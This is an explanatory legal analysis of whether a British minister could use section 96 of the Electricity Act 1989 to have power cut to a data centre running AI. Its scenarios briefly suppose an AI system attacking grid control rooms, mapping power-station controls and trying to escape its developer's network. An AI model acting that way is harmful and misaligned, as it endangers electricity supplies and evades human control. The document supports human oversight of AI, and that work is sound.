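# Electricity Act directions and AI data centres in Great Britain

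## How electricity reaches a British data centre

The *Electricity Act 1989* governs who may generate, carry and sell electricity in Great Britain. Section 96 lets the Secretary of State, in practice the cabinet minister for energy, give binding instructions known as directions to companies in the electricity industry. In principle, the minister might use a direction to have the power cut to a data centre, a building full of the kind of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. How well that would work in an emergency involving AI depends a good deal on who owns the equipment between the power station and the computers. Data centres mostly own very little of it. They buy electricity, as a factory or a hospital does, while section 96 is aimed at the companies that produce, carry and sell it.

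### The companies along the route

Each of these activities needs its own licence. Under section 4 of the Act, it is an offence to generate electricity to supply premises, or to transmit, distribute or supply it, without a licence or an exemption, and a court can fine offenders. The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority grants nearly all the licences. The Office of Gas and Electricity Markets (Ofgem) does the Authority's day-to-day work, and its *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably. Ofgem also sets the conditions of each licence and acts against companies that break them. As a regulator, it does not run power stations or own wires.

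The power starts at a generating station, such as a gas plant, a nuclear reactor or a wind farm. The owner of a large station holds a generation licence, while many small stations run under an exemption. Some power comes from abroad through interconnectors, the large cables that join the British grid to those of other countries. Their operators hold interconnector licences. According to Ofgem's *What we regulate*, Britain can import and export around 10% of its electricity this way.

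Power travels from the station over the transmission system, the network of high-voltage lines that crosses the country. Much of it runs at 400,000 volts (400 kV). The owners of these lines hold transmission licences. The main owner in England and Wales is National Grid Electricity Transmission, part of the National Grid group, and SSEN Transmission is one of the Scottish owners. The cables that bring power ashore from offshore wind farms often belong to companies with no other business. Ofgem's *All Electricity Licensees* (2025) lists separate transmission licence holders for the London Array and Sheringham Shoal wind farms.

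Transmission, as the Act defines it, ends at a substation, a site where transformers change the voltage and switches connect or disconnect lines. From there, the power normally passes to a distribution network, which carries it to homes and businesses. The company that runs the network holds a distribution licence. In most places, this is a single regional company called a distribution network operator.

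The Act describes distribution lines as "low voltage", but the term covers much higher voltages than it does in everyday use. According to *Demand connections reform*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, high voltage means 132 kV and above in Scotland, but only above 132 kV in England and Wales. A 132 kV cable, which could feed a small town, is therefore legally low voltage near London but high voltage near Glasgow. The difference affects which licence the owner needs.

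A supplier sells the electricity and sends the bill. It holds a supply licence and does not own the wires. Parliament barred any one company from holding a distribution licence together with a supply or generation licence. When a data centre changes supplier, its electricity still arrives through the same cables and switches. A minister who wanted to cut off a site's power would therefore be more likely to succeed through the company that runs the cables than through the supplier.

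Electricity generation and demand have to match from moment to moment because the wires store almost nothing. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances them. The government set up NESO in October 2024 under the Energy Act 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)*, and it took over from a company in the National Grid group. NESO is a public corporation of the energy department and holds the electricity system operator licence, which covers directing the flow of power onto and over the transmission system. It does not generate or sell electricity, and it neither owns nor is responsible for the lines and substations that carry it. It can, however, instruct the companies that own the equipment.

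NESO also handles new connections to the transmission system. It forms the queue and issues the offers, according to National Grid's *Customer webinar with live Q&A* (2026), while the transmission owners design and build the works on their lines and the distribution operators handle the local works. The customer's contract is with NESO. National Grid Electricity Transmission may build the nearby substation but does not contract directly with the customer, according to National Grid's *Connections process FAQs*.

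All of this concerns Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). The Act's licensing rules and Ofgem's remit cover activities there and in the surrounding waters. Northern Ireland has its own electricity system, regulator and law. However, most published figures on data centres are for the whole United Kingdom, so they include sites in Northern Ireland.

### Megawatts, gigawatts and terawatt-hours

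Press reports on data centres sometimes confuse units of power with units of energy. Watts measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Watt-hours measure energy, the amount of electricity a site uses over a period. A site that draws one gigawatt for a thousand hours uses one terawatt-hour (TWh).

The average British data centre in 2025 was a 12 MW site, according to evidence that NESO gave to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee. At full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, such a site would use about 0.1 TWh. Data centre companies have asked for around 1.8 GW at Uxbridge Moor, a substation under construction west of London. National Grid's *Uxbridge Moor substation site* compares this to adding a mid-sized city to the grid.

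Owners and officials usually describe a data centre by its capacity. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), defines this as the maximum power the site can draw. Actual use is much lower. NESO forecasts that data centres will have 5.2 GW of connected capacity in 2030 and use just over 20 TWh that year. Running at full power all year, they would use about 45.6 TWh, so the forecast implies average use of roughly 44% of capacity, or 2.3 GW. One reason is that sites fill up slowly. People in the industry told NESO that demand takes seven years on average to build up after a site connects, and that some of the larger sites may never reach full capacity. The effect of a power cut depends on the power a site is drawing at the time, which its headline capacity can overstate by a factor of two or more.

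### Where a data centre joins the network

Almost all the data centres in NESO's 2025 figures were connected to distribution networks. These sites take their power from the regional operator's cables, as a large factory would, and that operator is the company with switches on the line.

The largest new sites are connecting to the transmission system instead. In England and Wales, the transmission owner usually lowers the voltage at its own substation and delivers the power from there. According to Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026), Ofgem long assumed that large customers would need this service, and until recently they were offered no alternative. Customers in Scotland can already ask for a high-voltage connection, and Ofgem is working with NESO and National Grid to extend the choice to England and Wales. At Elstree in Hertfordshire, National Grid is building a 132 kV substation next to its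 existing 400 kV one to connect five data centres with a combined demand of 1 GW. Switching off five sites of that size behind one substation would be very different from switching off about eighty average ones spread across several regional networks.

On a new business park or a data centre campus there may be another company in between. Independent distribution network operators have existed since 2004. They hold distribution licences from Ofgem just as the regional companies do, but they can work anywhere in the country, as Electrical Review's *IDNOs could unlock grid capacity constraints for data centres* points out. A developer has the local network built and the independent operator then takes it over, usually the whole of it from the point where the development joins the wider grid down to the meters. One such company, mua, specialises in data centres. It owns and operates equipment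 up to 132 kV and monitors it remotely around the clock, according to mua's *What we do*. The regional operator may then have no switch that serves one building on the park and leaves its neighbours alone, whereas the independent operator probably has. (The Act also allows some private networks to run under an exemption, with no distribution licence at all.)

A large site can use more than one of these routes. National Grid's *MSIP Re-opener Report* (2024), a request to Ofgem for funding, describes plans for a Microsoft data centre in north Acton, west London, with a demand of 120 megavolt-amperes (roughly 120 megawatts). Microsoft first approached the regional distribution operators, which could not connect the site soon enough, so it applied to the system operator for a direct link to the transmission network. Meanwhile, UK Power Distribution, an independent operator, applied for two connections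 at National Grid's 66 kV substation in Willesden. National Grid then learned that all these connections were for the same building and agreed to treat them as one project.

Four connections run to Microsoft's own 66 kV substation. Two come through UK Power Distribution from the Willesden 66 kV substation. The other two come directly from National Grid's 400 kV substations at Willesden and Kensal Green, each with a transformer that lowers the voltage to 66 kV. National Grid could have met its obligations more cheaply with three connections from Willesden alone. Microsoft wanted supplies from two separate places because it had decided against backup diesel generators, and it agreed to pay the extra cost. National Grid gave August 2027 as the completion date.

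Cutting off this building would mean switching off all four connections. UK Power Distribution could switch off only two. National Grid could probably switch off all four, since even the independent operator's circuits begin at a National Grid substation. Although Microsoft has a substation and an unusually robust supply, National Grid calls it the customer throughout the report.

### A customer and not a licence holder

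A data centre normally needs no electricity licence, because it uses power on its own premises and using power is not a licensed activity. Section 96 allows a minister to direct licence holders, as well as exempt generators and suppliers, and an ordinary data centre is none of these. To affect a data centre, a minister relying on the section would therefore have to direct someone else, most likely NESO or the network operator whose equipment feeds the site.

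A developer that wants to own the high-voltage line and substation between its site and the transmission system needs a transmission licence or an exemption from the Secretary of State. This arrangement is an exception, but it may become more common. Ofgem reports strong demand from developers, who hope to connect sooner and more cheaply by building the equipment themselves. It considered publishing its interpretation of the Electricity Act to help them, but decided against it because projects differ too much for one interpretation to cover them all and investors would want more certainty than a regulator's opinion could give. In June 2026 Ofgem said it would consult that autumn on a new standard licence for independent transmission owners. The government may also create an exemption for a whole class of projects.

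Whether a minister could give directions to a data centre company under such a licence depends on who holds it. Ofgem's examples include a customer that owns the equipment itself, an unrelated third party, and a special company that several customers set up together. In the first case, the data centre company would hold the licence, and a minister could direct it by name. In the other two, a separate business would hold the licence and the data centre would remain a customer. On-site generation complicates this further, because a site with its own gas turbines may count as an exempt generator.

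### Inside the server hall

On site, the power goes through more transformers to the computer racks and their cooling equipment. The owner of the building often does not own the computers. Clark and colleagues describe a co-location data centre as one where a third party operates the building and rents out space. An AI company that rents a hall there may have no dealings with the electricity industry, and a minister's order would affect its machines only through the network operator and the landlord's equipment.

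AI developers use the computers to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks. A trained model is a set of files, so many data centres can run copies of it at once.

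Training AI models and running them can place different demands on the grid. Stakeholders have told Ofgem that a training site may be better able than a cloud data centre to cut its demand on request. Running models for customers gives a more varied load than traditional cloud work, according to Regen's *Data centre development gains traction in NGED's licence areas*. But these are tendencies, and an electricity meter records how much power a site takes, not what the power is used for. Even NESO, which sees more of the system than anyone, told MPs that the scale of demand from AI training in Great Britain "remains unclear". A minister who wanted to stop a particular training run would have to ask the data centre's operator or its tenants which building to cut off.

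## What section 96 lets a minister order

Section 96 has seven short subsections and has hardly changed since 1989. The current text from the UK Parliament shows only two amendments, both from a 2012 order on smart meters, which added the service that carries data between household meters and electricity suppliers. They make little difference to data centres.

### The purposes of a direction

The minister can give a direction for only two purposes. One is to preserve "the security of buildings or installations" that companies use to generate, transmit or supply electricity, or for connected purposes. An order to post guards at a substation would fit. An order to take a control room's computers off the internet during a cyberattack probably would too, although the section does not define "security". The list of activities leaves out distribution, but a local substation surely serves a purpose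 connected with supply.

The other purpose is to mitigate the effects of a civil emergency, which subsection (7) defines as a natural disaster or other emergency that the minister thinks is, or may be, likely to disrupt electricity supplies. How this definition applies to AI is a separate and difficult question. The wording seems to let the minister act before an emergency begins, since it refers to one "which may occur". The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), the official plan for sharing out electricity in a long shortage, assumes that the power also covers an emergency already under way.

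For either purpose, the direction has to "appear" to the minister to be "requisite or expedient". "Expedient" is a low standard, because the minister need only think that the direction would help, even if other measures might also work. The Act's general duty on ministers to protect electricity consumers does not apply, because it covers only functions under Part I and section 96 is in Part III. A court could still review the decision, but it would consider whether the minister's opinion was lawful and would be slow to substitute its own.

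National security is not one of the two purposes of section 96, although people often describe the section as a national-security power. The phrase appears only in the subsections on secrecy. If a minister believed that an AI system was helping a hostile state to steal military secrets, with no risk to electricity supplies or to the industry's sites, section 96 would give the minister no ground for a direction, however serious the threat.

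### General and particular directions

Subsection (1) covers directions "of a general character", and subsection (2) covers a direction to do, or not to do, "a particular thing". The Act does not explain how to tell the two apart. An instruction to all distribution companies to keep their emergency plans up to date would presumably be general, and one to disconnect a named site by six o'clock would be particular.

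To cut off one data centre, a minister would need to give a particular direction, which must specify what the company has to do. A network operator would struggle to act on an order to stop all AI training in Slough, so it would be better for the direction to name the site or the circuits.

The minister can give many companies the same instruction. According to ESEC, the minister could in principle direct all the affected network operators to carry out rota disconnections, which are planned power cuts that move from one group of customers to the next. The minister would decide how long and how deep the cuts would be, on advice from NESO and others, and would amend the direction if either changed. Section 96 sets no time limit, so a company must obey a direction until the minister varies or revokes it under section 107.

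### Consultation and delivery

The minister has to consult a company before giving it a direction of either kind. The section makes no exception for urgent cases, but it sets no minimum consultation period, whereas a minister who wants to grant a new licence exemption has to allow at least 28 days for comments. In an emergency a phone call might be enough, as long as the company had a real chance to point out problems, such as that the cable to the data centre also feeds a hospital.

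The minister has to consult only the company that will receive the direction, not the data centre, its tenants or Ofgem. For a direction to the whole industry, the government could probably use the Industry Emergency Response Team, an existing group under ESEC that brings together the energy department, Ofgem, NESO and the network companies.

Directions must be in writing, and sending one by email could delay it. Section 109 allows documents to be served electronically only if the recipient has agreed, and treats such documents as served on the next working day. If this rule covers directions, one emailed on a Friday evening would not count until Monday. The rule may not cover them, because section 96 uses "give" and section 109 applies to documents that someone has to "serve". The safe course would be to deliver a paper copy to the company secretary.

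### The duty to obey

Subsection (3) requires the company to give effect to a direction despite any other duty "by or under this Act". For distribution companies, those duties include connecting customers on request, and their licences add many more obligations. In ESEC, the UK Government takes the view that the override extends to licence conditions where they conflict with the direction. On that view, a network operator that cut off a data centre on the minister's orders would not breach its licence.

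Duties from other laws still apply. For example, the company would still have to keep its engineers safe, and could not use section 96 to justify skipping the usual precautions for high-voltage switching.

### Parliament and secrecy

Parliament does not vote on a direction. The minister has to lay a copy before each House, but the section sets no deadline for this and gives neither House a way to cancel the direction. Other parts of the Act give Parliament more control. For example, before the minister can issue social or environmental guidance to Ofgem, a draft has to lie before Parliament for forty days, and either House can stop it.

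The minister need not lay a copy if, in the minister's opinion, disclosure would be against the interests of national security or the commercial interests of any person. Subsection (5) also allows the minister to impose secrecy on others. If the minister notifies someone that disclosure would harm national security or some other person's commercial interests, that person must not reveal "anything done by virtue of this section", and no other law can require them to. A company with such a notice could apparently refuse a freedom of information request, if it were otherwise subject to one.

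Under the two subsections, the minister can withhold a direction from Parliament to protect the commercial interests of the company that received it, but cannot use those interests as a reason to stop the company from disclosing it. Unless the minister has given notice, section 96 does not stop a network operator from telling a data centre why its power went off.

The secrecy rule may reach more people than the rest of the section. Subsection (3) requires obedience from "a person to whom this section applies", meaning the companies in subsection (6), whereas subsection (5) refers only to "a person". On a literal reading, the minister could forbid an ordinary data centre to talk about a direction without being able to direct the data centre itself. A court might instead decide that subsection (6) limits the whole section. Section 96 sets no penalty for talking, whereas unlawful disclosure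 under section 98, which protects business statistics that companies give to the government, carries up to two years in prison.

### Who has to obey

Subsection (6) covers every licence holder. Section 6 of the Act now lists eight kinds of licence, including generation, transmission, distribution and supply licences and the system operator licence that NESO holds. Because subsection (6) refers to licence holders in general, it did not need amending to cover NESO's new kind of licence.

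Section 96 also covers anyone who has an exemption to generate or supply electricity, but it does not mention people with an exemption to distribute or transmit it. The owner of a private network on a business park could therefore fall outside the section, even though they have the switches that could isolate a single building. The gap may be small in practice, because many of these owners also sell electricity to the people on their networks and so probably count as exempt suppliers.

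The gap could matter more for the largest new sites if the government does exempt developers who own their high-voltage lines from needing a transmission licence. An exempt owner would not have to obey a section 96 direction unless it also generated or supplied electricity. The minister could avoid this problem by using section 5 of the Act to make the exemption conditional on complying with ministerial directions on specified matters.

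### Data centres that generate or sell electricity

A data centre that only buys power is a customer and falls outside subsection (6). One with its own generators is harder to classify. The Act requires a licence or exemption only from those who generate electricity to supply premises or to enable someone else to supply them. Electricity counts as supplied only if it reaches the premises at least partly through a distribution system, or comes from a substation that the transmission system feeds.

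An operator that powers servers from a diesel generator in the same building is probably not supplying electricity in the Act's sense, so it needs no exemption and section 96 does not apply. The same reasoning covers gas turbines that power only the building next to them. A campus of several buildings is less clear, because its private cables might count as a distribution system, particularly in England and Wales, where lines of up to 132 kV are legally low voltage.

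A data centre operator that sells power to the grid is generating electricity to supply other people's premises, so it needs a generation licence or an exemption. Section 96 applies in both cases, however little power the operator sells. Discharging a battery also counts, because the Act treats turning stored energy back into electricity as generation. A data centre that normally buys all its power but discharges a battery into the grid on winter evenings for extra income could therefore be an exempt generator.

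Most small generators rely on class exemptions, which cover everyone who fits a description. A 2001 order contains the main ones, and under it a station that exports less than 50 MW has generally needed no licence. Section 5 does not itself require members of a class to register, so the minister might not know which data centres were exempt generators and would have to find out before consulting them.

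Landlords may also be open to directions as electricity suppliers. A co-location company buys electricity and passes it on to the tenants who rent its halls, often at a charge. If each hall counts as separate premises, the landlord is supplying electricity and needs a licence or an exemption. The 2001 order has exemption classes for reselling electricity and for supplying it on site. A landlord that relied on one of these would be an exempt supplier, and the minister could direct it by name. Section 96 may therefore apply more readily to a company that rents out space than to an AI company that owns its building and uses all the power itself.

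The limits on what the minister could order such a company to do are unclear. Subsection (2) does not limit the "particular thing" to the activity that brought the company under the section. Read literally, it would let the minister tell a data centre that sells a little battery power to stop drawing electricity from the grid, or even to switch off its servers, if that seemed expedient for one of the two purposes. A court might well read the words more narrowly, since the Act regulates the electricity industry and has few provisions about what customers do with their power. An AI company could also reduce its exposure by putting the generators or batteries into a subsidiary, because a direction would then bind the subsidiary and not the company that runs the computers.

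### Penalties and enforcement

The Act does not make it an offence to ignore a section 96 direction. Section 107 creates a duty to obey one but sets no fine for disobeying. By contrast, a court can fine a company that fails without reasonable excuse to answer a request for statistics under section 98.

Ofgem probably cannot enforce a direction either. It can make orders and impose penalties when a company breaches a licence condition or one of the duties listed in Schedule 6A to the Act. That list includes neither section 96 nor section 107. The omission is striking because the UK Parliament has listed duties to obey other directions, including directions to NESO and distribution companies under section 17 of the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025.

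Ofgem could act if a company's licence had a condition about complying with section 96 directions, but a fine would come too late to affect an emergency. Ofgem must allow at least 21 days for objections before it imposes a penalty, and the company then has at least 42 days to pay. A provisional order, which Ofgem can make before finishing its usual procedure, would be quicker.

The minister's remaining option is probably to ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to order a company to comply. This is because the UK Parliament largely ruled out other remedies for breaches that Ofgem can deal with, but section 96 directions are outside that scheme. Judges can hear urgent cases within hours. Section 96 does not mention this route, so the minister would be relying on general law.

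A large network operator would be unlikely to refuse a direction, because it depends on its licence and deals with the energy department all the time. NESO would also be unlikely to refuse, because it is publicly owned. An exempt generator or supplier might be more likely to do so. A data centre landlord that had never thought of itself as part of the electricity industry might well dispute that section 96 applied to it, and the emergency could be over before the dispute was settled.

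### Contracts and compensation

Subsection (3) releases a company from conflicting duties under the Act. It does not mention contracts, which may require a network operator or NESO to keep a data centre connected. ESEC confirms that a section 96 direction overrides duties under the Act, but it mentions relief from contractual obligations only under the Energy Act 1976, and only while an Order in Council (a formal order the King makes on ministers' advice) is in force.

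ESEC also notes that rota disconnections are a permitted interruption under the electricity safety regulations of 2002. That permission would be less help to a company that had cut off a single data centre and left its neighbours connected, because this would be hard to describe as a rota disconnection.

A data centre that lost millions of pounds might therefore sue, but it would probably struggle. Contracts of this kind often excuse failures caused by a government order, and courts do not generally hold a company liable for failing to do what the law forbade. The outcome would still depend on the terms of each contract and the wording of the direction, whereas an express immunity would have settled the matter in advance. A cautious network operator would use the consultation to ask for a direction that left it no choice about which site to disconnect.

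The data centre may face claims of its own from tenants and customers. If the direction went to the network operator, the data centre would have had no legal duty to stop its service, so it would have to rely on the terms in its contracts on loss of power. A secrecy notice could make it harder to prove what had happened.

Section 96 provides no compensation for the company that obeys a direction or for the customer that loses its supply. Ministers can also give directions about fuel stocks and power stations, under sections 34 and 35 of the Act. The UK Government's *The Fuel Security Code* covers how the system operator and distribution companies recover their exceptional costs after those directions. Section 96 has no similar arrangement.

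### A separate national-security power over NESO

The minister can give directions on national-security grounds, but only to NESO. In 2023, the UK Government's *Future System Operator* consultation proposed a new power to direct the planned body, then called the Future System Operator, in limited circumstances related to national security. The trade magazine Utility Week reported one example from the proposal, in which the minister could order the operator not to award a contract to an outside firm that posed a security risk.

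The power is in NESO's licence. Ofgem's *Future System Operator draft licences consultation* (2023) included it as Condition B4, and Ofgem's *Electricity System Operator Licence* (2024) kept it under the same number. The licence took effect on 1 October 2024, according to the UK Government's *Designation of the National Energy System Operator (NESO)*. The Energy Act 2023 provided the authority to modify licences when NESO was set up.

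Under the test set out in an Ofgem notice, the minister has to believe that a national-security risk could make the energy system less safe, secure or resilient, or could interrupt essential services. This is broader than section 96 in one respect, because a threat to essential services can be enough even if electricity supplies are safe. Directions would also be easier to enforce than under section 96, because disobeying one would breach a licence condition and Ofgem could step in. The 2023 proposal expressly gave Ofgem that role.

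According to Utility Week, the government justified the new power by arguing that existing laws focused on emergencies with an "imminent severe risk to life" and could not necessarily be used in advance. That description fits section 96 poorly, because the section does not require a risk to life and allows for an emergency that has not yet happened. The government may have been thinking of other laws, or it may have doubted that a slow, long-term risk, such as reliance on an untrustworthy supplier, would ever count as an emergency.

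Condition B4 might help a minister who wanted to cut off a data centre, but a licence condition binds only the company that holds the licence, in this case NESO. The minister could order NESO to have a site disconnected, but the network owners own the switches, and the condition does not let the minister direct them. NESO would have to instruct them under its existing authority. If they doubted that this authority covered a national-security case, the minister might still need section 96.

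NESO may also be the source of the warning. Another condition in its licence requires it to tell the minister and Ofgem about any threat it thinks could harm a significant part of the energy system, and to advise them on how they could respond.

### Past directions

There appears to be no well-known example of a section 96 direction, though one could be among the papers that ministers have laid before Parliament since 1989. ESEC describes section 96 as something a minister might use, but gives no example of its use.

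This is weak evidence that ministers have never used the power. Almost any direction to a named company affects somebody's commercial interests, so a minister could usually find a reason not to lay a copy before Parliament. The minister might also order the company not to disclose the direction, and then nobody outside would know there was one to ask for.

Some orders would be easier to keep secret than others. Rota disconnections would be hard to hide because they would affect millions of people, and Britain has not had any since the Act was passed. An order to strengthen the fence around a substation, or to replace a suspect piece of equipment, could stay secret indefinitely. If a minister ordered a single data centre to be disconnected, its customers would notice the outage within seconds but might never learn about the order.

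## Whether an AI emergency would meet the legal test

No court appears to have ruled on what section 96 means by a civil emergency, and there is no known direction to serve as a precedent. Whether an emergency caused by AI would qualify therefore depends on the section's wording and on how judges have treated ministers' use of similar powers.

A minister can rely on a civil emergency only if one exists and the minister thinks it is likely, or may be likely, to disrupt electricity supplies. The direction must be meant to mitigate the emergency's effects, and it must go to a company that section 96 binds. This last condition is the easiest to meet when a licensed network operator owns the switches that feed the data centre.

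### How much depends on the minister's opinion

The wording leaves it to the minister to forecast disruption. If the minister believed an AI system was about to black out Kent, a court would ask whether that belief was honest and had a proper basis, rather than decide for itself whether the blackout was coming.

The phrase "may be likely" makes the test even easier to meet. Suppose the intelligence agencies see a one in ten chance that an AI system has broken into a control room, and engineers say a blackout would probably follow if it has. A blackout is then unlikely overall, but it may be likely, depending on whether the system has broken in, so the minister could probably act.

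The disruption does not have to be large either. Section 208 of the Water Industry Act 1991, headed *Directions in the interests of national security* (2008), gives ministers a similar power over water companies, but an emergency counts only if it would "seriously and adversely" affect all the inhabitants of an area, or a substantial number of them. Section 96 has no such threshold, so a power cut in one town, or perhaps on one industrial estate, could be enough.

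The Secretary of State's opinion probably does not settle whether there is an emergency. In subsection (7), "in the opinion of the Secretary of State" qualifies the likelihood of disruption, not the words "natural disaster or other emergency". The Act does not define an emergency, but in ordinary use the word means something serious that needs a prompt response. A problem that network planners have been watching for five years would be hard to call an emergency until it suddenly got worse.

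The supplies at risk must also be to premises in Great Britain or the waters around it, because section 96 uses the definition of supply in Part I of the Act. A blackout in Belfast or Dublin would not count unless it also threatened supplies in Great Britain, for example through the interconnectors.

A data centre's lawyers might also argue that the minister loses the section 96 power once an emergency has begun, because the section refers only to an emergency "which may occur". The *Water Industry Act 1991*, by contrast, lets a minister order a particular step to deal with an emergency that "has occurred or may occur". A court would probably look for a way to avoid leaving the minister without the power during an emergency, and it could say that an emergency in progress may still get worse.

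### The narrow and wide readings

The word "effects" is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI system is attacking the grid and also emptying people's bank accounts. The minister can give a direction to protect the electricity supply, but it is less clear whether they can give one that would protect only the banks.

On a narrow reading, section 96 exists to protect electricity supplies, so the minister may mitigate only a disruption of supplies and the harm that follows from it, such as hospitals losing power. On a wide reading, the threat to electricity only determines whether an emergency qualifies, and the minister may then mitigate any of the emergency's effects, including the thefts.

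The best argument for the narrow reading comes from water law. Section 208 covers emergencies that disrupt water supplies or sewerage, and those that involve widespread "destruction of or damage to life or property". It also allows directions in the interests of national security. Section 96 has neither provision. The comparison is more directly relevant to which emergencies qualify than to which effects the minister may mitigate, but it suggests that Parliament gave ministers a narrower role in electricity than in water.

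Other parts of the Act support the same reading. The heading of section 96 is "Directions for preserving security of electricity supplies etc.", although the "etc." leaves some room for argument. Part I requires ministers to protect the public from the dangers of generating, carrying and supplying electricity, but does not mention dangers from how customers use it.

The UK Government also seems to favour the narrow reading. ESEC defines an "electricity supply emergency" in almost the same words the Act uses for a civil emergency. This is only modest evidence, since a plan for electricity shortages would focus on shortages anyway, and a government document cannot settle what an Act means.

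The best argument for the wide reading is the Act's wording. Parliament wrote "the effects of any civil emergency" without saying which effects, although it did limit which emergencies count. Some of those effects must be non-electrical, because most of the harm in a blackout is to people, not the grid. The narrow reading can also produce odd results. Under it, if a flood swamped a substation and cut off a village, the minister could not direct the network company to lend its boats to rescue people whose houses still had power.

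A court might readily accept the boats but be much more reluctant to accept a direction that shut down a private business outside the electricity industry. Judges tend to want clear words in a statute before they accept that a minister has that power, so the narrow reading is probably the safer guide to AI cases. The choice of reading doesn't matter if cutting off a data centre would help to protect electricity supplies, because the direction then passes on either one, even if it also protects the banks.

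### Four possible AI emergencies

The clearest case is a cyberattack on grid companies by an AI system running in a British data centre. The attack is an emergency, it threatens electricity supplies, and switching off the AI system's computers should reduce the damage. The direction would not have to end the attack, as long as the minister thought it would help. The minister would still need evidence that the attack was coming from that data centre, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines. Cutting the power would also be hard to justify if the system had already installed malicious software in the control rooms and the attack could continue without the data centre.

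A dangerous training run that does not threaten electricity supplies would fail the test. For example, if officials believe that a model a company is training will help people make biological weapons, that does not meet the definition of a civil emergency. The wide reading does not change this, because it expands only what the minister can do about an emergency that already qualifies.

The minister could try to find a link to electricity by arguing that someone might use the model to start a pandemic, and that a bad enough pandemic could leave control rooms short of staff. By that reasoning almost any catastrophe would qualify, so the reference to electricity supplies would exclude very little. A court would probably say that the emergency was the possible pandemic and that the connection with a training run was too remote. However, if tests showed that the model could break into grid control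 systems and had tried to get out of the developer's network, the minister would have a plausible reason to expect disruption, even though the attack had not begun.

The third case is a local network strained by AI demand. The threat to the electricity supply is obvious, and disconnecting a large data centre would relieve it at once, but the strain may not count as an emergency. Steady growth in demand is a matter for planning and investment. If a transformer failed on a freezing evening and the remaining equipment could not carry the load, that would be much closer to an emergency.

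Even then, the network companies would usually act first. According to the UK Government, NESO and the distribution operators handle sudden shortfalls in generation under the industry's own technical rules, and ESEC is for longer or more serious problems. But officials can consider using parts of it early "if a problem is looming". The danger AI itself poses is irrelevant in this case, because a data centre streaming films would put the same strain on the network. A minister who cut off only the AI companies would need a reason for treating them differently.

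A dangerous model running abroad is the hardest case, because the companies the minister can direct do not power the computers it runs on. If the model were attacking the British grid, there could well be a civil emergency, since section 96 does not require the cause to be in Britain. Section 108A extends some of the Act's provisions to foreign companies, but only where those provisions already concern places outside Great Britain, and it does not make a data centre operator in Texas a licence holder. The minister could tell interconnector operators to stop exporting electricity, but this would not target a particular data centre in France, which would still draw power from the rest of the French grid.

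A direction could still help protect the grid from a foreign attack. For example, the minister could order British network companies to disconnect vulnerable systems from the internet or control substations by hand for a few days. The minister could not give such orders if the foreign model threatened something other than electricity.

### Protecting electricity installations

The other purpose of section 96, preserving the security of the industry's buildings and installations, does not require an emergency, or that the minister expect any disruption to supplies. An AI system quietly mapping the controls of a power station might not yet be a civil emergency, but it would threaten the station's security.

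The wording does not require the protective step to take place at the installation itself, which would help the minister. Disconnecting a data centre in Slough could preserve the security of a control room in Warwick if the control room was being attacked from there. Preserving security may be a better basis for a direction than the emergency purpose, because it avoids any dispute about the meaning of "emergency" or "effects".

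Courts generally apply old statutes to new technology when the words allow it, so the Act could cover an AI emergency even if Parliament was thinking of fences and guards in 1989. The 2012 amendment supports this reading because it extended the same protection to installations that carry smart meter data, where hacking is at least as great a concern as break-ins.

The harder cases would not meet the test under this purpose. A training run that does not threaten the electricity supply does not threaten power stations either. An overloaded transformer is at risk of damage, but "security" more naturally means protection from attack or intrusion, so treating every overload as a security problem would stretch the word's meaning.

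### Using the power for the wrong purpose

The data centre's operator could ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, for judicial review, in which the court decides whether a government decision was lawful. An obvious argument would be that the minister had used a power over electricity to regulate AI.

The leading case on ministerial discretion is *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board was paying them too little compared with farmers further from the big markets. The minister could send complaints to a committee of investigation but refused to send this one, and an official told the farmers that the minister had "unfettered discretion". The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. Lord Reid held that a minister must use a discretion to promote "the policy and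 objects of the Act", and that the court decides what these are.

Under *Padfield*, a section 96 direction must serve the objects of the Electricity Act, so a minister's sincere belief that AI is dangerous is not enough. *Padfield* also limits what "expedient" can mean. Section 96 lets a minister do what is expedient for electricity supplies or installations, but it does not cover a direction chosen mainly because it makes the government look decisive. *Political Expediency in Administrative Law*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, includes *Padfield* in its notes on decisions influenced by political expediency.

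Ministers can also act unlawfully by using a genuine power as a threat. In *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office* (1976), a man had bought a television licence for £12 shortly before the price rose to £18. The Home Office told people like him to pay the extra £6 or lose their licences. It had the power to revoke licences, but the Court of Appeal held that it could not use that power to collect money Parliament had not allowed it to demand. A minister who threatened to cut off an AI company's electricity unless it delayed a new model would face much the same objection.

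Ministers often have mixed motives for a decision. A minister might want to stop an attack on the grid and also be glad to see the model switched off. That should not matter if protecting the grid was the true reason for the direction, but it would if emails showed that officials had decided to stop the model first and looked for a link to electricity afterwards.

### Getting the facts right

In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords considered a power with very similar wording. The education secretary could give a council "such directions" as "appear to him to be expedient" if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. A newly elected council in Tameside had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, arguing that a change so close to the new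 school year would cause disruption.

The minister lost the Tameside case. Lord Wilberforce accepted that judging the facts was the minister's job, but said the court must check that the facts existed and that the minister had taken them into account. Several of the minister's points, about teachers' appointments and building contracts, failed when examined. The remaining complaint concerned 240 selective places among about 3,000 pupils, and over 90 per cent of the existing school allocations would not have changed. The case note *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* also refers to a duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information.

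A minister considering cutting off power to a data centre would therefore need to find out whether the model is running in that building, what it has done to the grid or what tests suggest it could do, and who else would lose power. In an emergency the answers could be rough, but the minister could not just assume them. A short written record of advice from NESO and the government's cyber specialists would make the direction much easier to defend.

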